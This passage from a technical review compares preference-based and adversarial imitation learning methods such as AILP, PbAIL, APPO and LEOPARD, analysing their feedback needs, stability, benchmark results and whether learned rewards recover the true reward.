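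The leftover term acts as an exploration bonus. PEBBLE's initial exploration phase, which AILP copies, uses a similar reward, based on a state's distance from its near neighbours among the states already visited. The leftover term would in effect continue this phase throughout training. The effect would be weaker in a real network, where actions share weights and much of the change might be a uniform drop in every score.

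It is uncertain whether AILP's code keeps the term. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix optimises the demonstration loss at every iteration and makes no exception for an empty demonstration set, so read literally, it keeps the term. In the experiment with a weight of 100 on the preference loss, AILP performed much as it did without demonstrations. The agent's term has little influence at that weight, so it was probably either absent from the preference-only runs or unimportant in them.

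If the term is absent, AILP is close to ordinary preference learning. The labels train the corrected reward, r = φ + log πₖ, and the agent maximises φ = r − log πₖ. Maximising r − log π is the standard way to add an entropy bonus to a reward. AILP does the same but replaces π with a slightly older policy, πₖ, and SAC adds a small entropy bonus of its own. The agent's reward still falls for actions it takes more often, but only because of the entropy bonus −log πₖ.

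Removing the demonstrations also exposes a weakness in the hinge loss. The loss is zero when the two returns are equal, so a corrected reward that was the same everywhere would satisfy every label. Demonstrations prevent this by linking φ to a density ratio. AILP still learned without them, perhaps because the code requires a margin between the two returns or because training overshoots the point where they are equal.

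### How much the missing demonstration matters

On the window open task, Taranovic and colleagues varied how many labels the teacher added every 5,000 steps. The table gives success rates in percent. The imperfect demonstration came from a partly trained agent.

| Labels per 5,000 steps | No demonstration | One imperfect demonstration | One expert demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.3 | 100 | 96.7 |
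| 15 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 65 | 83.3 | 85 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 75 | 76.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 55 |

With one label per round, the agent succeeded 8.3% of the time without a demonstration and 75% of the time with an imperfect one. The imperfect demonstration alone led to only 6.7% success. So even poor positive examples can help greatly when labels are scarce, though the size of the effect may not carry over beyond the single task tested.

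The comparison between AILP and PEBBLE is less precise. Taranovic and colleagues report learning curves for both methods on six tasks, without a table of final values, and summarise their preference-learning results as "comparable to the state of the art". This gives no strong reason to choose AILP over PEBBLE when there are no demonstrations.

### The worst reward that fits the labels

A third approach, which Kang and Oh (2025) present in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, has a real opponent. The agent learns from stored trajectories and preference labels on pairs of them, without expert demonstrations or interacting with an environment. A reward fitted to the labels may be too high for some action that the data rarely contains, and the agent may then choose that action with no chance to discover the mistake.

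Earlier theory dealt with this by training the agent against the worst reward among all those that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. Searching that set is impractical with neural networks. Kang and Oh's method, APPO, allows any reward but penalises departures from the fitted reward, r̂. The reward player minimises

V_r(agent) − V_r(data) + λ · E|[r(τ) − r(τ′)] − [r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′)]|

where V_r is the expected return under reward r, and τ and τ′ are random trajectories from the data. The first two terms are the agent's lead over the data, which the agent tries to maximise. The last term measures how far r changes the differences between returns, which are all that the labels determine. In Sikchi and colleagues' terms, the policy is the leader.

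Suppose the data contains action A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%, and the fitted rewards r̂ are 1, 0 and 3. The 3 is a mistake caused by a few wrong labels. An agent trained directly on r̂ would always pick C.

With λ at 3, the reward player can stop this with only a small penalty. If the agent always picks C, lowering C's reward by one point cuts the agent's lead by 0.99. The penalty is 0.06, because only 2% of random pairs contain C exactly once. The reward player would lose by lowering A's reward against an agent that always picks A, since each point would cut the lead by 0.5 and add a penalty of 1.5. That penalty is larger because half of all pairs contain A exactly once. The best policy under these rules picks C about 7% of the time and A otherwise.

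The weight λ therefore controls how strongly the labels influence the agent. At 50 or above, the adversary gains nothing by attacking C, so the agent always picks it. At zero, the labels have no effect, and the game becomes the classical form of IRL with the stored data replacing the expert's demonstrations. The agent then copies the data exactly and picks B 49% of the time.

### Playing the game without an environment

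Estimating V_r(agent) would normally require practice. APPO avoids this by training a critic, Q, in place of a separate worst-case reward. Any critic implies a reward, because the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

By a standard identity, the agent's lead over the data also equals the sum, over recorded states, of Q for the agent's action minus Q for the recorded action. Training has three steps, and the last two repeat.

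1. APPO fits r̂ to the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. The critic lowers Q for the agent's actions and raises it for the recorded actions, while a penalty keeps the implied reward close to r̂.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with a higher Q.

The second step resembles a discriminator's update, with recorded actions as positive examples and the agent's actions as negative ones, but the penalty lets the labels override it.

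### What the guarantee requires

Kang and Oh prove that APPO can come within ε of the best policy's return if it has enough data. The number of labels it needs grows in proportion to

C²κ²H · log(|R| / δ) / ε²

Here H is the length of an episode, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, δ the allowed probability of failure, and κ a constant that is large if some comparisons are nearly certain. Halving ε multiplies the number of labels by four and the bound on unlabelled trajectories by up to 16. The earlier method needs fewer unlabelled trajectories, but nobody can run it with general networks.

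The difficult requirement is coverage, measured by C, the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy and its probability under the policy that produced the data. If a task has one correct sequence of 25 actions and the data policy picks the correct action half the time, C is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and the formula squares it. The theorem also requires λ to exceed C, which would leave the reward player with almost no influence. Kang and Oh cite a proof that offline preference learning must depend on coverage of whole trajectories. The theorem supports the design of the game, but it cannot explain good results from 500 labels.

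### Results on stored robot data

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher. They chose datasets from which an agent cannot learn if the rewards are random or constant. This matters because offline agents can sometimes do well with a meaningless reward by staying close to good data.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The "fixed reward" baseline uses the same kind of fitted reward as APPO but trains its agent with IQL, a standard offline algorithm. The "true reward" column also uses IQL.

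| Task | True reward | Fixed reward, 500 labels | APPO, 500 labels | Fixed reward, 1,000 labels | APPO, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88 | 10 | 54 | 8 | 59 |
| Button press with wall | 56 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Dial turn | 75 | 61 | 81 | 69 | 81 |
| Box close | 93 | 29 | 18 | 27 | 34 |
| Drawer open | 100 | 98 | 88 | 98 | 99 |
| Lever pull | 98 | 79 | 76 | 89 | 77 |
| Sweep into | 79 | 28 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
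| Sweep | 98 | 87 | 27 | 88 | 17 |
| Average | 86 | 49 | 54 | 51 | 56 |

APPO has the higher average, but each method does better in eight of the 16 comparisons. APPO's advantage comes mainly from the two button tasks, and it does far worse on sweep, where doubling the number of labels did not help. Kang and Oh fairly describe its performance as comparable to the best existing methods.

The comparison does not show how much the opponent contributes, because APPO and the baseline also differ in how they train the critic and the policy. That difference may also explain why APPO beat the agent with the true reward on dial turn and on the button task with a wall. Kang and Oh varied the opponent's weight and found that APPO learned over a wide range of values, and that tuning the weight made results better and more stable.

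### Adversarial imitation or preference learning?

Of these methods, APPO best fits the name adversarial imitation. Its reward player lowers the agent's score relative to recorded behaviour, as GAIL's discriminator does, and if λ were zero the agent would imitate that behaviour. AILP fits the name mostly because of its origins. Even if its code keeps the leftover term, the network only lowers the agent's scores, so the agent has nothing to copy.

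The stronger argument is that all of these methods are preference learning, because the labels determine what counts as good behaviour. An imitating agent stops improving when it matches its examples. APPO uses its stored data only as a safe reference point, and its agent is meant to depart from that data wherever the labels justify it. "Adversarial" fairly describes how APPO handles uncertainty, but "imitation" is misleading for a method meant to surpass its data. T-REX and PEBBLE are neither adversarial nor imitative. Direct preference optimisation trains language models on labels without a separate reward network, so it has no second player.

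Adversarial imitation is possible in principle without demonstrations. A teacher could pick the best of the agent's own early attempts, and a discriminator could use them as positive examples until better ones replaced them. Jing and colleagues' selection loop and PAIL both work partly in this way, but they start from demonstrations. Without them, an agent would first have to produce attempts worth selecting, the same obstacle that stopped preference-only agents in Montezuma's Revenge.

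## How much feedback and interaction do these methods need, and how stable are they?

The methods described so far need a teacher's time for preference labels, a demonstrator's time for recordings, and the agent's practice in its environment. A method can need less of one by using more of another. The table shows what three of these methods used in their main experiments.

| Method | Preference labels | Demonstrations or stored data | Environment steps |
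|---|---|---|---|
| AILP | About 3,200, on pairs of trajectories up to 250 steps long | One expert demonstration | 800,000, after an uncounted exploration phase |
| PbAIL | 1,225, on pairs of clips up to 60 steps long | 50 beginner trajectories | 1 million |
| LEOPARD | Number set separately for each task, on pairs of clips 16 or 32 steps long | Ranked demonstrations | 256,000 on Cliff Walking to 8 million on Lunar Lander |

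The label counts are hard to compare. An AILP label can require watching 500 steps of new behaviour, while a LEOPARD label requires at most 64. PbAIL's 1,225 labels compare every pair of 50 clips, so they cover at most 3,000 different steps. The simulated teacher's preferences are always consistent, so these labels amount to one ranking of the clips. Inserting the clips into a sorted list one at a time would give the same ranking with at most 237 comparisons. PAIL did well with 60 labels, partly because its reward only has to rank ten demonstrations.

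### Trading demonstrations for labels

Taranovic and colleagues varied both kinds of feedback on the window open task. The table gives AILP's success rates in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for expert demonstrations and the second for imperfect ones. The teacher labels a batch of pairs every 5,000 steps, so there were 160 rounds of labeling if these runs lasted 800,000 steps like the main experiments.

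| Labels per round | Total labels | No demonstrations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,200 | 98.3 | 96.7 / 100 | 81.7 / 86.7 | 88.3 / 100 | 93.3 / 98.3 | 98.3 / 95 |
| 15 | 2,400 | 78.3 | 100 / 98.3 | 90 / 98.3 | 96.7 / 95 | 93.3 / 96.7 | 95 / 98.3 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 71.7 | 98.3 / 96.7 | 91.7 / 86.7 | 100 / 98.3 | 98.3 / 100 | 96.7 / 100 |
| 5 | 800 | 65 | 85 / 83.3 | 85 / 73.3 | 96.7 / 81.7 | 96.7 / 93.3 | 91.7 / 93.3 |
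| 1 | 160 | 8.3 | 76.7 / 75 | 70 / 58.3 | 86.7 / 86.7 | 88.3 / 95 | 88.3 / 91.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 / 6.7 | 70 / 28.3 | 88.3 / 26.7 | 83.3 / 30 | 86.7 / 28.3 |

Without labels, adding more imperfect demonstrations soon stops helping. The success rate rises from 6.7% with one demonstration to 28.3% with three, then stays below about 30% with up to nine. With 160 labels, a single imperfect demonstration yields 75%.

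Extra expert demonstrations can replace preference labels. On this task, five demonstrations without labels gave 88.3% success and one demonstration with 800 labels gave 85%, so four more demonstrations helped about as much as 800 labels. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 800 comparisons of very short clips would take about an hour, and full trajectories take longer to watch. If someone can demonstrate the task well, recording a few more demonstrations probably takes less time than labeling.

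In the grid, demonstrations and preference labels each help most when the other is scarce, although Taranovic and colleagues call the improvements from the two "orthogonal". At 20 labels per round, demonstrations made no clear difference to the success rate.

Small differences in the grid probably mean little. Every figure is a multiple of one sixtieth, which would fit six runs of ten attempts per cell. If so, a single failed run would lower a cell's figure by 17 percentage points. This could explain why four of the six rows show worse results with three expert demonstrations than with one.

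### PbAIL with fewer labels

After PbAIL's main test, Zhang and colleagues cut the number of labels from 1,225 to 300 by comparing only 25 of the 50 clips. The teacher therefore saw only half the clips, though the agents could still use all 50 stored trajectories. As before, a random policy scores 0 and an agent fully trained on the true reward scores 1.

| Task | Stored data | CAIL, 1,225 labels | CAIL, 300 labels | PbAIL, 1,225 labels | PbAIL, 300 labels |
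|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Humanoid Standup | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

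PbAIL fell from 0.76 to 0.14 on Half Cheetah, and it ended below the data it learned from on both Half Cheetah and Walker2d. CAIL did better with fewer labels on five of the seven tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer labels make it easier to settle the weights on the demonstrations, which keeps the adversarial training steadier. However, most of CAIL's gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that CAIL does not depend much on the number of labels in this range.

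PbAIL's decline is harder to explain. The simplest method that fits a reward to the labels, which trains an agent on the labels alone, averaged 0.23 before the cut and 0.24 after it on the six tasks other than Pusher, although Zhang and colleagues say that all such methods became significantly worse. On Pusher, it was far worse than random both times. The real labels also keep the same weight in PbAIL's objective, because their loss is an average over however many there are.

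The reliability network may be the weak point. It can treat any virtual preference as mistaken, and with only 25 labelled clips, there is less evidence to show when the network is wrong. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not test PbAIL without the network at 300 labels.

### PbAIL with human labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods with human preference labels on four datasets of stored behaviour. Datasets labelled "medium-expert" contain data from a partly trained agent and an expert, while those labelled "medium-replay" contain data from a partly trained agent's training history.

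| Dataset | Stored data | Labels only | CAIL | PbAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.44 | −0.01 |

CAIL scored highest on three of the four datasets, and PbAIL led on the fourth by only 0.02. That fourth dataset was the only one where PbAIL improved on its stored data, and on Walker2d medium-replay PbAIL did no better than a random policy. PbAIL's scores on the two medium-expert datasets had standard deviations of about 0.35, so its results varied greatly between runs.

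The drop is a reason to be cautious about PbAIL's results with simulated teachers, but it does not show that human error was the cause. The data may also have contributed, because the medium-expert datasets contain much better behaviour than the beginner data in the main experiments, and CAIL benefits more than PbAIL from good data. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the annotators or say how many labels they gave. A fair test would collect human and simulated labels for the same clips.

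### How much practice the agent needs

A real robot taking ten steps a second would need about 28 hours to complete PbAIL's million environment steps and more than four and a half days to complete LEOPARD's four million on Ant. PbAIL's figure excludes the training of the agents that produced its stored data.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm greatly affects how many environment steps these methods need. Orsini and colleagues compared three off-policy algorithms, including SAC and TD3, with PPO, which learns almost entirely from fresh data. PPO needed far more steps, while the off-policy algorithms performed similarly to one another overall. In most tasks, keeping all of the agent's past experience worked best. Brown and colleagues used PPO for LEOPARD's two tasks with discrete actions, which may be one reason Lunar Lander took eight million steps.

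Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy saved surprisingly little interaction with the environment. The cloned policy usually got worse quickly because the critic and discriminator that guided its first updates were still random. Mixing expert data into the agent's stored experience helped only slightly, but on Humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the agent's own significantly reduced performance. They suspect that the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations and gives the expert steps too much reward.

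Demonstrations without actions may be a better way to save effort. In the same study, a discriminator given only states did almost as well as one also given actions, and it did better with human demonstrations of opening a door. Video recordings could therefore be useful, but AILP would need changes to use them because its correction assumes that the discriminator compares the expert's actions with the agent's.

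### LEOPARD against AILP

The clearest published result in which another method outperforms AILP comes from Brown and colleagues' 2025 experiments with LEOPARD, which covered four environments with 16 random seeds each. The experiments also tested DeepIRL, which first learns a reward from the demonstrations, then refines it with preferences. DeepIRL and AILP require choosing how long to train the reward network in each round, so the table gives each method's best score on each task across the settings tried.

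| Feedback | Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and preferences | LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations and preferences | AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Demonstrations and preferences | DeepIRL, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Demonstrations only | LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Demonstrations only | AILP | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |
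| Demonstrations only | DeepIRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

With both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD outperformed the other methods by a wide margin in every environment. With demonstrations alone, its lead was less consistent, and DeepIRL had a higher average on Cliff Walking, though the difference was within the noise.

AILP's scores are suspiciously low. On Half Cheetah, it scored 25 after two million steps, about what a robot would score by standing still, whereas in Taranovic and colleagues' own experiment on this task, it roughly matched PEBBLE after 800,000 steps. AILP also scored lower on three of the four tasks when preferences replaced half of the demonstrations.

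Brown and colleagues used their own implementation of AILP, which kept its loss functions but left out the initial exploration phase and the rule for choosing which pairs to label. They argue that this is fair because LEOPARD could use both too. The training schedule may be a more important difference. Brown and colleagues alternated between training the reward network and the agent only eight times. On Half Cheetah, this left about 222,000 environment steps between reward updates, whereas the original AILP updates its discriminator every 20 steps.

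Such long gaps are much less harmful when the reward stays useful as the agent improves. AILP's agent trains on φ, which is correct only for the policy the discriminator was last trained on, so large policy changes between discriminator updates can overshoot, as in the earlier two-action example. If the new implementation also trained its agent on φ, the schedule alone could have caused much of the failure.

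Two other choices favoured LEOPARD. It used the rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods ignored, and Brown and colleagues set the amount of feedback for each task based on how much LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well. The experiments show that LEOPARD learns effectively from limited feedback, but the comparison is too uneven to rank it against AILP as originally designed. PAIL's large lead over AILP also depends on a new implementation.

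### AILP in simulated traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* adapts AILP to train a traffic generator, using recorded traffic as demonstrations. A driving agent trains in simulated traffic while the generator learns to produce traffic that the agent handles badly. A program provides the preferences, favouring whichever traffic scenario gives the driving agent a lower return, so the method needs no human labels.

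The table compares five ways to create the training traffic. The driving agents trained with TD3 and five random seeds, then drove through held-out scenarios. ADV-0, the study's proposed method, trains its generator directly on preferences, without a discriminator, and refreshes those preferences as the driving agent improves.

| Training traffic | Route completed | Crash rate | Driving return | Safety cost |
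|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 67.2% | 34.4% | 42.7 | 0.600 |
| Generator trained only on recorded traffic, with harder traffic selected | 69.0% | 31.4% | 44.4 | 0.590 |
| Generator trained on fixed preferences | 71.8% | 37.8% | 43.1 | 0.597 |
| Generator trained with AILP | 70.7% | 29.1% | 45.5 | 0.571 |
| ADV-0 | 74.3% | 25.5% | 48.6 | 0.520 |

AILP came second on three of the four measures, so this version works. ADV-0's crash rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than AILP's, but ADV-0's rate varied by about 3 points between seeds, and the study gives no such figure for AILP. ADV-0's lead in driving return is clearer. Some of the test traffic came from ADV-0's own generator, which may have helped it slightly. The comparison does not show how much human feedback either method would need, and the study's computing-time measurements do not include AILP.

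### Choosing the agent's reward

Most attempts to stabilise these methods change either the reward that the agent receives or the way the reward network trains. The first important choice is the formula that turns the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. The next table shows how much the reward can differ between formulas, both for a state-action pair that looks very unlike the expert's (D = 0.01) and for one that looks very similar (D = 0.99).

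| Formula | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Variant: log D | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| AIRL: h = log D − log(1 − D) | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| FAIRL: −h · exp(h) | 0.05 | 0 | −455 |
| DAIL | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Orsini and colleagues compared the first four formulas in 2021. FAIRL, which comes from Ghasemipour and colleagues' work on divergences, did so much worse than the rest that they dropped it from their main experiment. They blame its exponential term, which can make rewards extremely large, and limiting the size of the rewards improved its performance significantly. Another problem is that FAIRL's reward rises with resemblance to the expert only until h reaches −1, then falls. In the two-action example, an agent that chooses each action half the time would get −0.75 for A and 0.37 for B, although the expert prefers A.

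AIRL's advantage with demonstrations from trained agents, mentioned earlier, appeared in experiments with absorbing states. Without these states, GAIL's always-positive reward formula did much better than the others on tasks where longer episodes usually meant better behaviour. GAIL's advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added. Much of that advantage therefore came from the formula's bias towards survival.

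### Do bounded rewards help?

A bounded reward limits how much one overconfident discriminator output can affect the critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate can be up to 100 times the largest single-step reward. If D is 0.99 at every step, GAIL's formula gives a return of 461, whereas DAIL's return cannot exceed 100.

The evidence that bounding rewards helps on its own is mixed. Orsini and colleagues found that, leaving FAIRL aside, clipping large rewards gave only small gains with GAIL's formula and none with the other two. DAIL improved on GAIL by more than this in Chirra and colleagues' 2025 tests, so its advantage may depend more on the shape of its formula, which gives almost no reward for very poor behaviour, than on its bounds.

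DAIL improves on the hand-designed formulas that Orsini and colleagues compared, but Chirra and colleagues did not use preference labels. AILP could probably use DAIL's formula for the agent's reward and keep the corrected log ratio for comparing trajectories, since it already uses separate scores for the two. Testing this combination would show whether DAIL still helps when the discriminator also has to fit preferences.

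### Keeping the discriminator in check

The discriminator can also become too confident because it learns too quickly. Orsini and colleagues found that its best learning rate could be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. A slower discriminator is less likely to separate the two sets of behaviour perfectly before the agent can respond.

Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, addresses the same problem. Spectral normalisation worked best overall. It limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, so similar state-action pairs cannot receive very different scores. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, often did about as well. Regularisation made little difference on the easier tasks but mattered on Humanoid and harder ones.

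LEOPARD has a different safeguard. It adds a penalty for large changes in reward between consecutive steps:

penalty = average of (r at this step − r at the next step)²

This gives the agent a smoother reward to follow. It also discourages large rewards, because doubling every reward quadruples the penalty. Without such a limit, the network could keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the rewards for demonstrations and those for the agent's behaviour. The drawback is that some goals involve a sudden change in reward. For example, a reward that arrives only when the window is fully open would incur a large penalty at that step.

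### Discarding old labels

AILP uses at most 300 preference labels, which affects how to interpret the lower-feedback rows of the window open grid. By the end of training, agents that receive five or 20 labels per round both use 300 labels, but the agent that receives 20 uses more recent ones.

| Labels per round | Steps covered by the latest 300 labels | Success without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
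| 20 | 75,000 | 98.3% |
| 15 | 100,000 | 78.3% |
| 10 | 150,000 | 71.7% |
| 5 | 300,000 | 65% |

The results are consistent with newer labels being more useful but do not prove it, because agents with more labels per round also had more feedback early in training.

Old labels may cause a particular problem for AILP. To score a recorded trajectory, it adds the log-probability that the current policy would choose each recorded action. As the policy becomes more consistent, it gives extremely low probabilities to actions from much older policies. The discriminator has to compensate for these large negative numbers to rank behaviour the agent no longer produces, a problem that a separate static reward avoids.

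In the driving experiment, by contrast, old labels can become wrong as the driver improves, because a traffic scenario that defeats a beginner may be easy for a better driver. The generator trained on fixed preferences used labels based on the first version of the driver, and the resulting driver crashed more often than one trained on recorded traffic alone. ADV-0, which updates its labels, had the lowest crash rate. This supports replacing labels when what they measure has changed, which is a different reason from AILP's.

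### When to stop training the reward

In each round, a reward network can train too briefly to learn from new feedback, or so long that it memorises the data. Brown and colleagues point out that the right duration depends on the kind of feedback. Demonstrations are usually very different from the agent's behaviour, so a network learns to separate them in a few passes. Preferences compare two examples of the agent's own behaviour, and the network takes longer to learn to tell these apart.

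LEOPARD stops training when the loss has changed by less than 10% for three steps in a row. For example, if the loss goes from 1.00 to 0.80, then 0.74, 0.70 and 0.67, the first change is 20% but the next three are about 8%, 5% and 4%, so training stops. Training is also limited to 256 passes through the smallest dataset.

This rule avoids choosing a fixed number of passes for each task, but it checks only the training loss. A network that has memorised its data can also have a steady training loss, so the rule can't detect overfitting directly. Checking a few held-out labels would detect it, but would leave fewer labels for training.

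The rule did not work reliably for AILP. With both kinds of feedback, it gave AILP's best score on Lunar Lander, −684, while the fixed settings scored between −813 and −2,270. On Ant it gave the worst score, −1,130, compared with 150 for the best fixed setting. DeepIRL could not use the rule because its loss has no lower bound and may never converge.

### The cost of finding good settings

Stable results often depend on the choice of settings, and published counts of labels and environment steps leave out those used for tuning. Orsini and colleagues varied dozens of settings at random. Their main performance figures estimate what a researcher could expect after trying about 13 combinations and keeping the best. They also found that some settings have to be tuned together, especially the discriminator's learning rate and regularisation.

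Papers may barely mention details such as normalisation, which rescales each number in the state to a similar range. Yet normalisation often affected performance more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm did, greatly improving it on some tasks and reducing it on others. Two papers can therefore report different results for the same method even if both implemented its main algorithm correctly.

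PbAIL also needed task-specific tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried three strengths of weight decay for its reward network and three for its reliability network, then chose the best values for each task. They tuned the reward networks of the two simpler preference baselines the same way but describe no such tuning for CAIL. This makes CAIL's lead with human labels more impressive and PbAIL's lead in the main experiments less so.

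In simulation, researchers can pick the best settings by measuring each agent's true return. Someone who uses preferences because no reward function exists would instead have to train several agents with different settings and ask the teacher to compare the results. Trying 13 combinations of settings with AILP would take more than ten million environment steps.

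## Do these methods recover the reward behind the preferences?

An agent can learn to act well without the method producing a usable reward. For example, GAIL's discriminator ends up outputting ½ for everything the agent and expert do, so it can't be used to rank their behavior. There are three ways to test whether a method has recovered the reward.

1. **Ranking.** The learned reward puts new trajectories in the same order as the true reward.
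2. **Retraining.** A new agent that trains from scratch on the frozen reward performs well.
3. **Transfer.** A new agent also performs well on the frozen reward after the environment changes, for example because the window has moved or the arm is heavier.

A reward can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 recorded voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, without preference labels. The simplest reward, a weighted sum of features such as ice thickness and distance to the goal, was the worst at predicting a ship's next move and at training new agents, but it generated the most realistic complete routes. AIRL's reward predicted moves much better, and a new agent trained on it reached 59% of its destinations. However, the routes generated directly from AIRL's reward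 were at least 12 times too long.

### What could unlimited feedback reveal?

Many reward functions can fit the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ones would still fit given unlimited data from each kind of feedback.

Much of the ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that AIRL's h terms imitate. The function Φ is called the potential. Over a segment of n steps, the extra rewards telescope:

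(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. In an endless trajectory, the last state's term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this term, so shaping never changes the best policy.

Random outcomes create a second ambiguity. Suppose pushing a sticky handle opens the window half the time and jams it half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 1,000 for opening and −998 for jamming, so an expert would behave identically under both.

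The table shows what each kind of feedback does not determine about the reward. An entropy-regularised expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus, as SAC does. "Bradley-Terry errors" means that the teacher answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

| Unlimited feedback | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an entropy-regularised expert | Shaping, the split of reward between random outcomes, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
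| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
| Comparisons of segments of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of segments of any length, without errors | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything but the order of single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

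Errors make the labels more informative because their frequency shows how far apart two returns are. If a teacher prefers one clip 73% of the time, the returns differ by 1, but if an oracle always prefers it, the labels show only which return is higher. Knowing the order of the rewards is not always enough to choose the best action. Suppose attempts last one step and the agent can either take 3 points for certain or gamble on getting 0 or 5 with equal odds. An oracle's labels would fit rewards of 0, 3 and 7 as well as the true rewards of 0, 3 and 5. The gamble averages 2.5 points under the true rewards, which is worse than the certain 3, but it averages 3.5 under the others and so looks better.

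Most experiments on adversarial methods used an oracle that labels without error, in which case demonstrations and labels complement each other in principle. Demonstrations determine the scale of the reward if the weight of the expert's entropy bonus is known, but they cannot rule out shaping. Error-free segment labels can generally rule out shaping but cannot determine the scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources like these always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. If the teacher made Bradley-Terry errors, unlimited labels on segments of every length would make demonstrations redundant, so the reason to combine the two would be that labels are scarce. In practice the segments are usually equally long, which also leaves an additive constant in the reward undetermined.

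### When can an expert's log-probability serve as a reward?

AIRL's f and AILP's corrected reward both approach the log-probability of the expert's action once the agent visits each state as often as the expert does. For an entropy-regularised expert, this log-probability is a shaped version of the true reward.

Let V(s) be the expert's expected return from state s, including an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity after it takes action a. This expert chooses a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so

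log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The last two terms are a shaping reward with V as the potential. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for episodes of fixed length without discounting, where V is zero at the end. If the environment is also deterministic, the log-probabilities along a full trajectory add up to its true return minus V at the start.

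A two-move version of the window task shows how this works. Moving left loses 1 point and brings the arm to the handle, while moving right loses none and takes it away. The arm then pushes or waits. Pushing at the handle earns 3 points, and pushing elsewhere or waiting earns nothing.

At the handle, V is log(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05, and away from it V is log 2 = 0.69. At the start, V is log(e^(−1 + 3.05) + e^0.69) = 2.28. The expert therefore moves left about 80% of the time.

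| Full attempt | True return | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then push | 2 | −0.28 |
| Right, then push or wait | 0 | −2.28 |
| Left, then wait | −1 | −3.28 |

The two columns differ by 2.28 in every row, so the log-probabilities rank the attempts correctly and get the gaps between them right. Single moves are different:

| Single move | True reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
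| Left from the start | −1 | −0.23 |
| Right from the start | 0 | −1.58 |
| Push at the handle | 3 | −0.05 |
| Wait at the handle | 0 | −3.05 |
| Wait away from the handle | 0 | −0.69 |

An oracle that compares single moves by true reward prefers right to left and rates waiting at the handle the same as waiting away from it. Ranking the moves by log-probability reverses the first preference and strongly favours waiting away from the handle. The errors come from the potentials at the two ends of a segment. The starting state's potential always counts in full. With γ at 0.99, the end state's potential keeps 55% of its weight after 60 steps, the usual length of PbAIL's clips, and 8% after 250 steps, the length of a full attempt in AILP's window task.

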